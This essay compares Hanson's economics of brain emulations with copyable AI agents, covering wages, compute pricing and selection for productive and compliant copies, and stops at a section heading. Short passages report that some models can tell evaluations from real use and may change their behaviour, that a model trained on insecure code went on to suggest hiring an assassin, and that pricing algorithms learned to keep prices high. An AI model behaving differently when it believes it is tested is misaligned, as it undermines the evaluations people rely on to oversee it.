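# What the economics of brain emulations predicts about copyable AI agents

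## Emulated workers, AI agents and what a comparison needs

A brain emulation, also called an "em" or an "upload", is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Since 1994 the economist Robin Hanson and others have worked out what would happen to work, pay and social life if such models existed and people could copy them like other software. Nobody has built one, but AI agents that run on language models now do a wide range of office work, and many copies of an agent can also work at once. How much of the economics of emulations applies to these agents depends on what the two kinds of worker have in common.

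### What an emulation is

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The builders would not have to understand the mind they were copying. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works, provided she knows the language it is written in. The builders would need a good model of each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) and a record of every unit's state and connections. The behavior of the whole brain should then follow.

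A model can imitate a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves "emulation" for models that produce the right outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics as the brain, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Today's AI agents are even further from emulation, since their developers train them on many people's writing and don't aim to reproduce any particular person.

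Brain emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. No team has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at the same time. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimeter. They have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

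### Hanson's article and his book

In the 1994 article, Hanson supposes that designing intelligence from scratch stays very hard while computers and brain scanning keep improving. The first software with human-level intelligence would then be uploads, and since nobody would know how to redesign them, they would keep human motives and abilities. Hanson can therefore apply the economics of ordinary people to them. He imagines someone offering an uploaded contract lawyer the money to make a copy of herself. She might accept if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and the copy could start work at once, with no childhood or training to pay for. He concludes that choices like hers would lead to a population explosion and a steep fall in wages.

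He also writes that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or once people learned enough about the brain to modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies. Many of the consequences he describes might then no longer apply.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016, revised and enlarged 2018) extends the exercise to a whole society, from cooling pipes to religion. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then repeatedly applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to build one consistent scenario. Where a detail is uncertain, he chooses the most likely or the simplest option, so he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the resulting world, pay is close to the cost of hardware, and most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human original.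 Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that exist for one short task.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by Scott Alexander, quotes a passage predicting that many tasks in the em world will take about an hour. According to the passage, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute, so a worker needs roughly one minute of rest for every ten of work, with breaks no more than an hour or two apart. The steps in this reasoning are modest, but they all depend on how human brains tire.

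Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting the analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of futures in which his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent of all futures. Even given these modest claims, Alexander thinks the analysis is more detailed than forecasters' abilities justify. He checked one of Hanson's precedents, a list of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900, and judged only eight even somewhat correct. He is also wary of the assumption that competition pushes people towards the most efficient institutions, because Watkins used the same logic to predict that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

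### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) report that the models behind current agents have hundreds of billions of weights, and call the reasons why they work "still largely mysterious".

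Further training then shapes how the model uses what it has absorbed. Developers reward answers that human raters would score highly, answers that fit a written list of principles, or success at a task such as repairing a program. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an account of the International AI Safety Report, capability gains increasingly come from this later stage.

Training produces a base model, which here means a trained model from which many products derive. Engineers often reserve that term for the model before its later training. A variant is a version that someone has changed by more training or by standing instructions placed before every conversation. The weights are a file, and copying the file copies the model. Most commercial developers keep their weights private. When a developer publishes them, the model is called an open-weight model, and anyone with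 the hardware can run it.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer passes text through the weights, obtains a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This text, called the context, serves as the model's working memory. An instance is one running session with its own context and task, and an agent is an instance that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so a single copy in a data center can serve many instances at once. Adding a worker often only requires opening another session, which uses compute (processor time, with the memory and power behind it) that providers commonly bill by the token.

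When the session ends, the weights remain unchanged and the context disappears unless someone has saved it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats this as a fact its models may have to come to terms with. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from the company's guiding document that raises the question of how Claude should feel about "losing memory at the end of a conversation" and about running as many instances in parallel. If the context is saved, it can be loaded into several new instances, which start with the same history and then diverge, much as Hanson's uploads do after a copy. But an em would bring decades of one person's life to its first day of work, while a new instance has only what training put into the weights and what its user supplies. *Homo Agenticus sapiens*, Strange Loop Canon's running list of observations about agents, locates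 their identity in prompts, memory, logs and permissions, and finds that they differ from one another much less than people do.

### The premises, one by one

Of Hanson's premises, cheap, exact copying is the one that AI agents meet most fully. The others need more care, beginning with the premise that the copied mind is human. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objected that the whole analysis tacitly assumes "ems are just as human as you or me". Whether language models come anywhere near that is in dispute. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, argues that their cognition is more human-like than people suppose, citing the kind of evidence that cognitive scientists gather from human subjects. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues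 argue that it is a mistake to view the models primarily as agents. They class them with writing, print and internet search as ways for people to use what other people know. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which models choose much as a textbook economic agent would and sometimes show human biases, but they also report work that challenges the idea that the models have stable preferences. They advise against simply relabeling the humans in existing economic models as AI agents.

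Ems and AI agents differ more clearly in where their motives come from. An em's wants would come from the life of the person it was copied from, while an agent's dispositions come from training that its developer designed. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic intends its general-purpose models to have, and concede that training may not always produce them. Caplan, however, expects employers to pick robot-like people for emulation, which would leave only a modest difference between ems and other AI.

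Ems and language models are both opaque. In *The Age of Em*, this opacity protects the workers' human character, because nobody can usefully reorganize a brain beyond a limited set of tweaks. It doesn't protect a language model's character, because developers can retrain weights they cannot read. Retraining can change behavior a great deal, though not always as they intended. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers trained only to write insecure code, but that also went on to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that training Claude in quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. Developers can therefore modify minds substantially but imprecisely, and substantial modification is one of the two developments that Hanson said would end the upload era.

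Merging copies was one of his examples of such modification. Two ems who had spent a day on different tasks could not combine what they had learned, although the book briefly considers a variation in which they could. Instances of a language model also diverge, but their developer can collect records of their work and train the next version on them. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy such improvements to all its agents. How well this works in practice is an engineering question.

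In Hanson's scenario, wages reach their floor by the time 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available. Billions of people could in principle volunteer to be scanned. AI has no such supply of ready-made minds, because each new base model needs its own training run, although a variant costs far less. Whether AI has enough entrants therefore depends on whether the real competitors are base models or variants. Hanson's assumption of competitive markets is also debatable. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm's costs may fall as its agents learn from their own output, which favors concentration, and that pricing algorithms in repeated games have learned to hold prices above the competitive level. But agents that compare offers for buyers at low cost would make markets more competitive.

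Finally, Hanson's contract lawyer consents to being copied, and the copy keeps its wages after repaying any loan it owes. An AI agent owns nothing, and the money goes to the companies that supply or deploy it. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood for agents as a possible reform, but note that there is not yet even a system for identifying and registering them. Some of Hanson's predictions do not depend on ems owning themselves, however. In his book, he allows for many legal regimes, including slavery, and argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning an em.

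| Premise | Emulations | AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole human mind with human motives | Memories, habits and wants of one person | Human concepts from text; dispositions from the developer's training | Disputed |
| Cheap, exact copying | A copy can run on any free hardware | The same, for whoever holds the weights | Shared |
| A mind too opaque to redesign | Limited tweaks only | Opaque, yet retraining changes behavior widely | Opacity shared, limit on redesign lacking |
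| Many potential entrants | Any person could volunteer for a scan | Costly base models, cheap variants | Disputed |
| Competitive markets, little regulation | Assumed, partly for simplicity | Forces pull in both directions | Disputed |
| Copies diverge and cannot be merged | Each copy keeps its own experience | Instances diverge; training can pool their records | Divergence shared, bar on merging lacking in part |
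| Workers may own themselves and be paid | Possible, though not in every legal regime | No legal identity and no income | Lacking |

The argument behind a prediction about emulations applies to AI agents only if its premises hold for them too. Hanson's argument for one-hour tasks does not apply, because it depends on human fatigue. AI tasks might still turn out to last an hour for some other reason, but that would not support his argument. The expectation that copies of one worker will repeat the same mistakes does carry over, since it requires only exact copying. Hadfield and Koh raise the same worry about firms that all deploy the same agent.

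### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show what follows from a set of premises and which of them a conclusion does not need, but testing whether the premises are true requires records of prices, market shares and product releases. These records describe real transactions, but they cover only a few years, and list prices do not show what sellers paid for compute. Deployed systems show which designs engineers found worth building. They are weak evidence of how common a practice is, because companies choose what to publish.

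Experiments allow researchers to change one condition at a time, but Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about current agents may not hold for later ones. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and may alter their behavior accordingly. Studies of human workers have a milder form of this problem. Incidents outside the laboratory partly make up for it, since a single case proves that a behavior can occur in the field, but not how often it does. Developers' actions under competitive pressure are better evidence than their promises, but there are few developers and they watch one another closely, so their choices are not independent observations. The forecasting record provides even less evidence, because Hanson made many predictions from one set of assumptions, and if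 a shared assumption fails, the predictions that depend on it fail together.

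## Economic theory of pay when workers can be copied

A shortage of lawyers raises lawyers' pay, and the high pay lasts because new lawyers take years to train. Copying a trained worker removes that delay. How far pay would then fall, and what would stop the fall, depends on who owns the worker, how many rivals it has and how scarce its hardware is.

### The contract lawyer's loans

In his 1994 argument, Hanson describes an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered the money to make a copy of herself and does not care whether the world contains more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with her skills and no possessions. Her answer depends only on the minimum income she thinks would make the copy's life worth living.

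Hanson then supposes that the copy, instead of receiving its computer brain and body as a gift, must borrow the money to buy them and repay the loan from its fees. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the lawyer still agrees to be copied, and a lender has good reason to fund the copy because it can practice law from its first day. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. But each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the fee slightly, so she keeps making copies until another could expect no more than her minimum.

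Wages would fall even if most other uploads rejected this reasoning. A few willing lawyers can be copied to supply the whole market, provided there are enough of them that they cannot conspire to demand higher wages. The wage falls to about the lowest that any of them accepts. Lawyers with higher minimums lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers grows, and many of those still working are copies of the same person. Wages take longer to fall in a trade where no upload has experience, because copies must first borrow money to learn it.

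Hanson thought pay could stop falling either because no capable upload thought another copy worth making, or because a worker paid any less would be too unproductive to earn even that. He expected selection to favor uploads willing to make copies for ever lower pay, which would push pay towards the second limit, subsistence. He also described how a family of copies might keep its price up. Training the first lawyer is expensive but copying her is cheap, as with software, so the family might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of training. It might have to decide centrally how many copies to make, because members free to copy themselves could undercut the others.

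In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that after 1,000 scans and 1,000 useful mind tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. If an hour of hardware and utilities cost $1, nearly all ems would earn less than about $4 for it. Most wage premiums would disappear, and ems who earn anything would earn about the same. Hanson calls ems poor only in the sense that their wages are close to the cost of running them, since they need not go hungry or fall ill. The factor of four is his own estimate, and there is no data on em wages to test it.

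### Machines that first raise wages and then lower them

The lawyer's story starts with a worker who can already do the whole job. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson lets machines improve gradually, using a standard growth model with one change. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. Ordinary computers multiply the value of labor, so more of them make each worker more productive. Machine intelligences add to labor instead: L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machine workers.

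While machine workers cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them. U is zero, and the human wage is α · Y/H, a constant fraction of output per person. This wage rises as the economy grows, which is how machines have mostly affected wages so far. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the last one earns what the same hardware would earn in any other use. The hardware's owner must recover both the interest on the purchase and the value lost as newer machines get cheaper. At 5 percent interest, with prices halving every two years, a $10,000 computer has to bring in about $4,000 a year. Humans who do the same work can't earn more than the machines do per unit of work, so their wages fall along with the price of computers.

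Using figures he calls conservative, Hanson finds that growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and that output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. In a more gradual version, computers take over one type of job after another. Each takeover displaces the people in that job but makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Once few enough human jobs remain, the displacement outweighs the gain. Human wages can again rise with total output if people keep wanting some services only from other people, and those services keep labor's exponent at 0.05, down from 0.25.

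Hanson's growth model applies whether machine workers own themselves or belong to someone else. Whoever pays to create a machine worker must get the money back, which Hanson notes can happen through an autonomous machine that repays its debt or through direct ownership. Wages fall in the same way in both cases, so this part of the theory still applies to AI agents even though they lack legal personality.

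### Wages measured in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where human wages settle in the long run. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of economically valuable work. Each kind of work then takes a finite, though perhaps very large, amount of compute. He also assumes that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

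Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Growth eventually stalls without bottleneck work, and if its quantity stays fixed while the economy expands, its price rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples. Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, because otherwise its price would rise until automating it justified any amount of compute. They may leave some supplementary work to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

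His formula for output is easiest to derive when all work is bottleneck work. Let Q be the total amount of compute and H(s) the number of people with skill s. Since compute now does some of every kind of work, a person who does a task that would otherwise take five units of compute frees five units for other uses. She contributes exactly what five more units of compute would. To add the most, she should do whichever of her possible tasks would take the most compute to reproduce. Restrepo calls this amount the compute-equivalent units of her skill, CEU(s). The economy therefore behaves as if it contained no people and a larger stock of compute, namely Q plus the sum of CEU(s) · H(s) over all skills. He also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Output is then proportional to this enlarged stock:

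Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s))

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it adds, so compute rents for A and a person with skill s earns

W(s) = A · CEU(s)

People earn less than this if their most compute-intensive tasks are supplementary work that firms have not automated. If their wages rose above this level, firms would automate the work.

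The formulas also show that labor's share of income can fall toward zero without a fall in wages. Suppose the whole workforce is equivalent to 100 units of compute and the economy has another 100 units in its data centers. Labor then gets half of all income. If the data centers grow to 9,900 units, labor gets 1 percent, but every worker earns the same as before. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a different model, in which an expansion of AI lowers labor's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, a measure of how readily firms swap one for the other, exceeds 1. A separate threshold determines whether wages rise or fall, so wages can rise while labor's share falls.

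In *The Age of Em*, by contrast, wages make up a growing share of income. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as wages. An em earns a wage and spends much of it on hardware, while the earnings of Restrepo's AI systems go directly to the owners of compute.

Restrepo goes further and argues that average human wages end up higher than before AGI. If a small representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they did in the old economy. The rest of the economy would lose what they now add, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If the economy already uses its workers efficiently, the move can't raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones. The argument covers only the average worker, and people with a particular skill may still lose a great deal.

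How the losses arrive depends on whether compute or methods for automating work are scarcer during the transition. If compute is scarcer, firms automate gradually, total wages rise smoothly, and the rent on compute declines towards its long-run level. If methods are scarcer, firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds out how. People whose skills machines cannot yet reproduce may earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when the last of their tasks is automated.

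Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would gain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but people today already work in a partly automated one and could lose from the move to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that doubling labor and compute would double output, because other inputs, such as rare-earth minerals, may run short. Restrepo had already conceded that his imaginary zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for those inputs. He argued that AGI would also help expand their supply, and that even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to other scarce inputs would still rise. This last argument is less reassuring for people who live on wages alone than for people who own land.

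In their reply, Thompson and his coauthors also question the supply of compute. They note that the performance per dollar of microprocessors improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, though they grant that graphics chips have kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate from a study of computer vision that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stays scarce, Restrepo's long run may be very far off.

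Thompson and his coauthors also doubt that compute can replace people in every kind of work. It can hardly replace athletes, for example, because spectators value human struggle. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on his paper, Restrepo answers that human performers would compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art that everyone valued without limit would support rising wages for only a select few.

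### When human wages fall

Restrepo's wage formula sets a ceiling on wages but doesn't determine whether people could live on them. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages may eventually fall too low to live on. He reasons that investment cannot multiply land, energy and some other inputs. If doubling both labor and capital raises output by only 87 percent because land is fixed, wages fall by about 7 percent with each doubling and halve after ten. In a human economy, wages stop falling at the subsistence level, because below it people starve and the supply of labor shrinks. Once AI can do every job, Barnett argues, the floor becomes the cost of keeping an AI running, which could be much lower.

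Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years after AGI arrives. He does not expect this to last, because if productivity grew even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, output per unit of input would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

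Barnett also rejects a common reassurance based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle implies that people could still find paid work, but it places no lower limit on their wages.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell finds that whether full automation would lower wages depends on whether output grows in proportion to inputs, or by less or more, and on whether machines replace workers perfectly or are still slightly more productive with people alongside them.

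| Returns to scale | Machines replace labor well but not perfectly | Machines replace labor perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell argues that workers need not lose income even if a robot could do their work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work is worth a day's pay, and under constant returns the owner of the power plant can charge that much. The intuition that wages would fall comes from single industries, where an influx of workers does lower the value of each. Extending it to the whole economy requires assuming decreasing returns. Hanson's growth model combines two assumptions that together lower wages. Its machines replace human labor perfectly, and its exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less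 than doubles output. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and his estimates cautious, but his prediction about wages also depends on that choice.

Trammell also describes a way wages could fall without either feature. Capital can go into tools for people or into production without people. If technology improves production without people much faster, investors shift money to it and workers have fewer tools. Wages can then fall even under constant returns. He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, since natural resources receive a small share of income. In the comments, Barnett agrees with him about the conditions but thinks the ones that favor very low wages are fairly plausible.

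Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages could collapse before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by the compute each requires and suppose that machines can do all tasks up to a limit that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. As the limit rises, the existing capital has to cover more tasks, while workers crowd into fewer. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall when the effect of crowding outweighs that gain.

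With capital K and labor L, people lose their scarcity value once machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks. Beyond that point, some people work on tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. In one of the paper's illustrations, effective capital is ten times labor, so the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91 percent. Wages begin to fall when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and lose about 85 percent of their value by the threshold, even though about 9 percent of tasks still require a human.

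More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages crash, and capital accumulation later makes labor scarce again. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task, however much people save. Trammell disputes how far they would fall. He argues that the low figure for wages after full automation results from which parameter the calculation holds constant, and reports that Korinek agrees there is no particular justification for that choice. In his view, theory alone cannot determine how low wages would settle.

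### Pay, price and the human wage

In the lawyer's story, the upload's pay is also the price a client pays for her work and the price a human lawyer must match to keep the client. For AI agents, these three amounts differ. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as something that firms can own and accumulate like capital, but that increasingly does the work of labor. The client pays a company for the agent's work, and the agent itself receives nothing. Wherever clients regard the agent and a competing human as equally good, the price of the agent's work sets a ceiling on the human's wage.

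People can have income without earning wages. Hanson described a future that eliminates "human abilities to earn wages" as one many would lament. Caplan objected at Econlib that biological humans live very well in the same forecast. They do so by owning capital, so someone who owns none gains nothing from this unless others share with her.

Unlike an upload, an AI agent also has no minimum income. An uploaded lawyer who insists on a life worth living charges more than her hardware costs, and her refusal to accept less can stop the copying. An AI agent makes no such demand, so the agent itself doesn't keep the price above the cost of compute. But its owner decides how many instances to run. In Hanson's story, each copy looks for its own clients and undercuts the others. A million instances of one model belong to one seller, who has no reason to let them compete and can stop adding instances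 when more would reduce profits. This matches Hanson's case of a family of copies under central control, with the control coming from ownership of the weights. The price falls to the cost of compute only if other sellers offer models that are about as good.

Suppose that a model needs half an hour on one accelerator, a chip specialized for AI, to do what a lawyer does in an hour, and that no lawyer will work for less than $30 an hour. The first rent in the table, $3 an hour, is realistic. IntuitionLabs found Nvidia's H100 chip listed at $3.99 an hour with two providers in October 2026. The second, $40 an hour, represents a severe shortage of chips. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the model and supervising its work.

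| For work that takes a lawyer one hour | Accelerator rent $3 an hour | Accelerator rent $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent receives | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of compute | $1.50 | $20 |
| Price with many rival sellers, and so the ceiling on a lawyer's wage | $1.50 | $20 |
| Price with a single seller | Just under $30 | Just under $30 |
| Surplus of a single seller | About $28.50 | About $10 |

The third row applies Restrepo's formula, with the rent as A and half an accelerator-hour as the CEU of a lawyer's skill. At the lower rent, competition between sellers of AI would limit a lawyer's pay to $1.50 an hour. At the higher rent, she could earn up to $20 an hour by matching the price of AI, though in this example she would rather stop working. At any rent above $60, hiring her would cost less than using AI even at $30 an hour, so pay tied to compute is low only when compute is plentiful.

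The surplus goes to whoever controls the scarce input. A company with the only good model can keep nearly all of the gap between its compute bill and the lawyer's fee. If many companies have good models but chips are scarce, the companies bid against one another for chips. One accelerator can do two hours of legal work in an hour, so a company could pay nearly $60 for that hour, and the accelerator's owner gets most of the surplus. Korinek and Suh likewise expect that compute could earn very high returns in the short term, and that its returns would fall back to those of other capital once investors had built enough compute. When good models and chips are both abundant, clients get the surplus through cheap legal work.

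More efficient models also lower the ceiling on the lawyer's wage at any given chip rent, but they can push the rent up. If an improved model needed only three minutes of chip time to do an hour of the lawyer's work, the compute would cost $2 even at a rent of $40 an hour. The same chip could then do twenty hours of legal work in an hour. As long as chips were scarce and clients still had legal work for which they would pay $30 an hour, companies would bid up the rent, and the ceiling would rise with it.

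## Theory of selection for productive and compliant copies

The lowest pay an uploaded lawyer will accept depends on her values. If people who think a hard life is worth living make the most copies of themselves, that view will become more common. Hanson's prediction of low pay is therefore partly a prediction that many emulations will hold it. AI agents have no minimum income, but some of their dispositions will still spread more than others, and people rather than the agents decide which.

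### How copying revives the selection of values

In 1994, Hanson started from a Darwinian argument. If children inherit their parents' values, over enough generations a species should come to hold the values that produce the largest population its technology can support. His example of people who value very large families is the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a small minority could eventually dominate, but among ordinary humans this takes many generations, and the world now changes faster than that. Uploads would remove the delay, because factories could produce new brains as fast as someone paid for them. Copying also passes on values more reliably than upbringing does, since a copy starts with everything the original believes and wants.

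Hanson expects lenders to speed up this selection by seeking out the few people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because capable people who will work hard for little pay are the safest borrowers. He also considers cruder methods, such as trying the equivalent of drugs or even torture on one copy after another, each from the same starting point. He does not advocate these methods, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

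Selection favors the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies. Uploads who copy themselves too little lose ground, while those who copy themselves too much become numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Leisure survives if it keeps a worker productive. A copy that will probably run out of money and lose its hardware can still be a worthwhile investment if the rare success pays enough, so selection favors people who would mind losing that copy no more than forgetting a drunken party. In a footnote, Hanson adds that selection should make uploads value short-term gains roughly logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth would matter to them about as much as halving it.

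In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. He also expects them to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable, religious, married and early risers, because these traits go with productivity. They might work 12 hours of each subjective day. They would flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than people do now, but they would also sell themselves harder and ask more directly for what they want. Hanson thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, though a weaker interest in art, sex or parenting is more likely.

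### Caplan's objection and Hanson's replies

On Econlib, Caplan asks why employers with so many people to choose from would not copy the most "robot-like" ones, whom he describes as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson bases much of his book on the inference that ems will do what people usually do in the same situation. Caplan argues that this inference fails if ems are copies of very unusual people, and that most of the book's detail is then roughly the opposite of what would happen. He also thinks workers selected so heavily for docility would pose no serious threat to humanity.

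In a later Bet On It post, *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience. Elsewhere on Bet On It, he compares ems to farm animals bred for docility. He also explains that an owner who relied on threats could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any other copy that fell short. These two arguments are in some tension, because if threats work so well on copies, an owner gains less by choosing a docile worker.

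Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that submission and working hours have varied widely in the past. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He expects that ems who are somewhat more submissive than modern workers can be understood in the same way.

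Hanson thinks extreme submission is unlikely because it would be inefficient. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he responds to Scott Alexander's suggestion that employers would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson argues that breaks raise output even among motivated workers, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships.

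Hanson also looked for evidence on docility. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reports that it belongs to a cluster of traits associated most strongly with neuroticism, but also with agreeableness and less openness to experience. These are three of the five broad factors psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Of these associations, only the one with agreeableness suggests that docile workers would be more productive in most modern jobs. He found little emphasis on docility in research on hiring or on slavery. However, his summary of slave prices in the American South includes a premium for slaves whose sellers guaranteed they would not run away, which looks very much like a premium for compliance.

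Much of the book depends on whether Caplan or Hanson is right. Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages and judged them 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside a few quibbles and misreadings and counts 12 disagreements among 19 claims, or 63 percent. He attributes half of the 12 to Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like, and says the figure would be 31 percent without it.

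Neither Hanson nor Caplan has direct evidence of how docile ems would become. Hanson's studies of productivity mostly concern workers who can quit, and Caplan proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure it. The outcome depends on how closely docility is linked to profit and on how many people employers can choose from.

### An example with the Price equation

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let z be a trait, such as compliance, and let w be the number of copies that each candidate leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

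Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies, E means the average over all candidates, and Δz is the difference between a candidate and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection. It contains the covariance of w and z, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of changes made during copying, and it is zero when copies are exact.

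Suppose an employer tests 1,000 emulations, keeps the most productive one and fills all 1,000 jobs with its copies. The winner's w is 1,000, every other emulation's is 0, and the average is 1. The first term then equals the winner's compliance minus the average compliance of all 1,000 tested.

If productivity follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates will lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If compliance has a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, a figure chosen only for illustration, that candidate's expected compliance is 0.3 × 3.2, or about one standard deviation above the mean. That is higher than the compliance of about five in six of the original candidates, but still an ordinary human level.

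With such a weak correlation, the winner also has about a 16 percent chance of being less compliant than the average candidate. Luck matters much less if the employer keeps the best 1,000 out of a million, although the expected shift is about the same.

When employers select for productivity alone, a larger candidate pool raises expected compliance only slowly. A post on Overcoming Bias puts the world's best person at any given task about six standard deviations above average. If the correlation between productivity and compliance were 0.3, that person's expected compliance would be a little under two standard deviations above average. Suppose that Caplan's robot-like people are three standard deviations more compliant than average, or about one person in 740. To expect that much compliance from the most productive of 1,000 candidates, an employer would need a correlation above 0.9, while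 an employer choosing from the whole world would need about 0.5. At lower correlations, employers would have to select for docility directly and accept less talent.

Once every worker is an exact copy of the same person, selection has no differences to act on, and the first term falls to zero. Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 1994. He wrote that after the uploads with the most extreme values had taken over, values could change only as fast as people drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

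The example also assumes that the correlation stays the same among extreme candidates. *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?*, a LessWrong essay, gives a reason to doubt this. Slight pressure to produce publishable work may lead scientists to do science that interests more people, but harsh selection on publication records makes them worry about publishing, and the science suffers. Selection for satisfied customers might likewise favor honest workers when it is mild, but favor those who are best at seeming satisfactory when it is very strong.

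### Who selects AI agents

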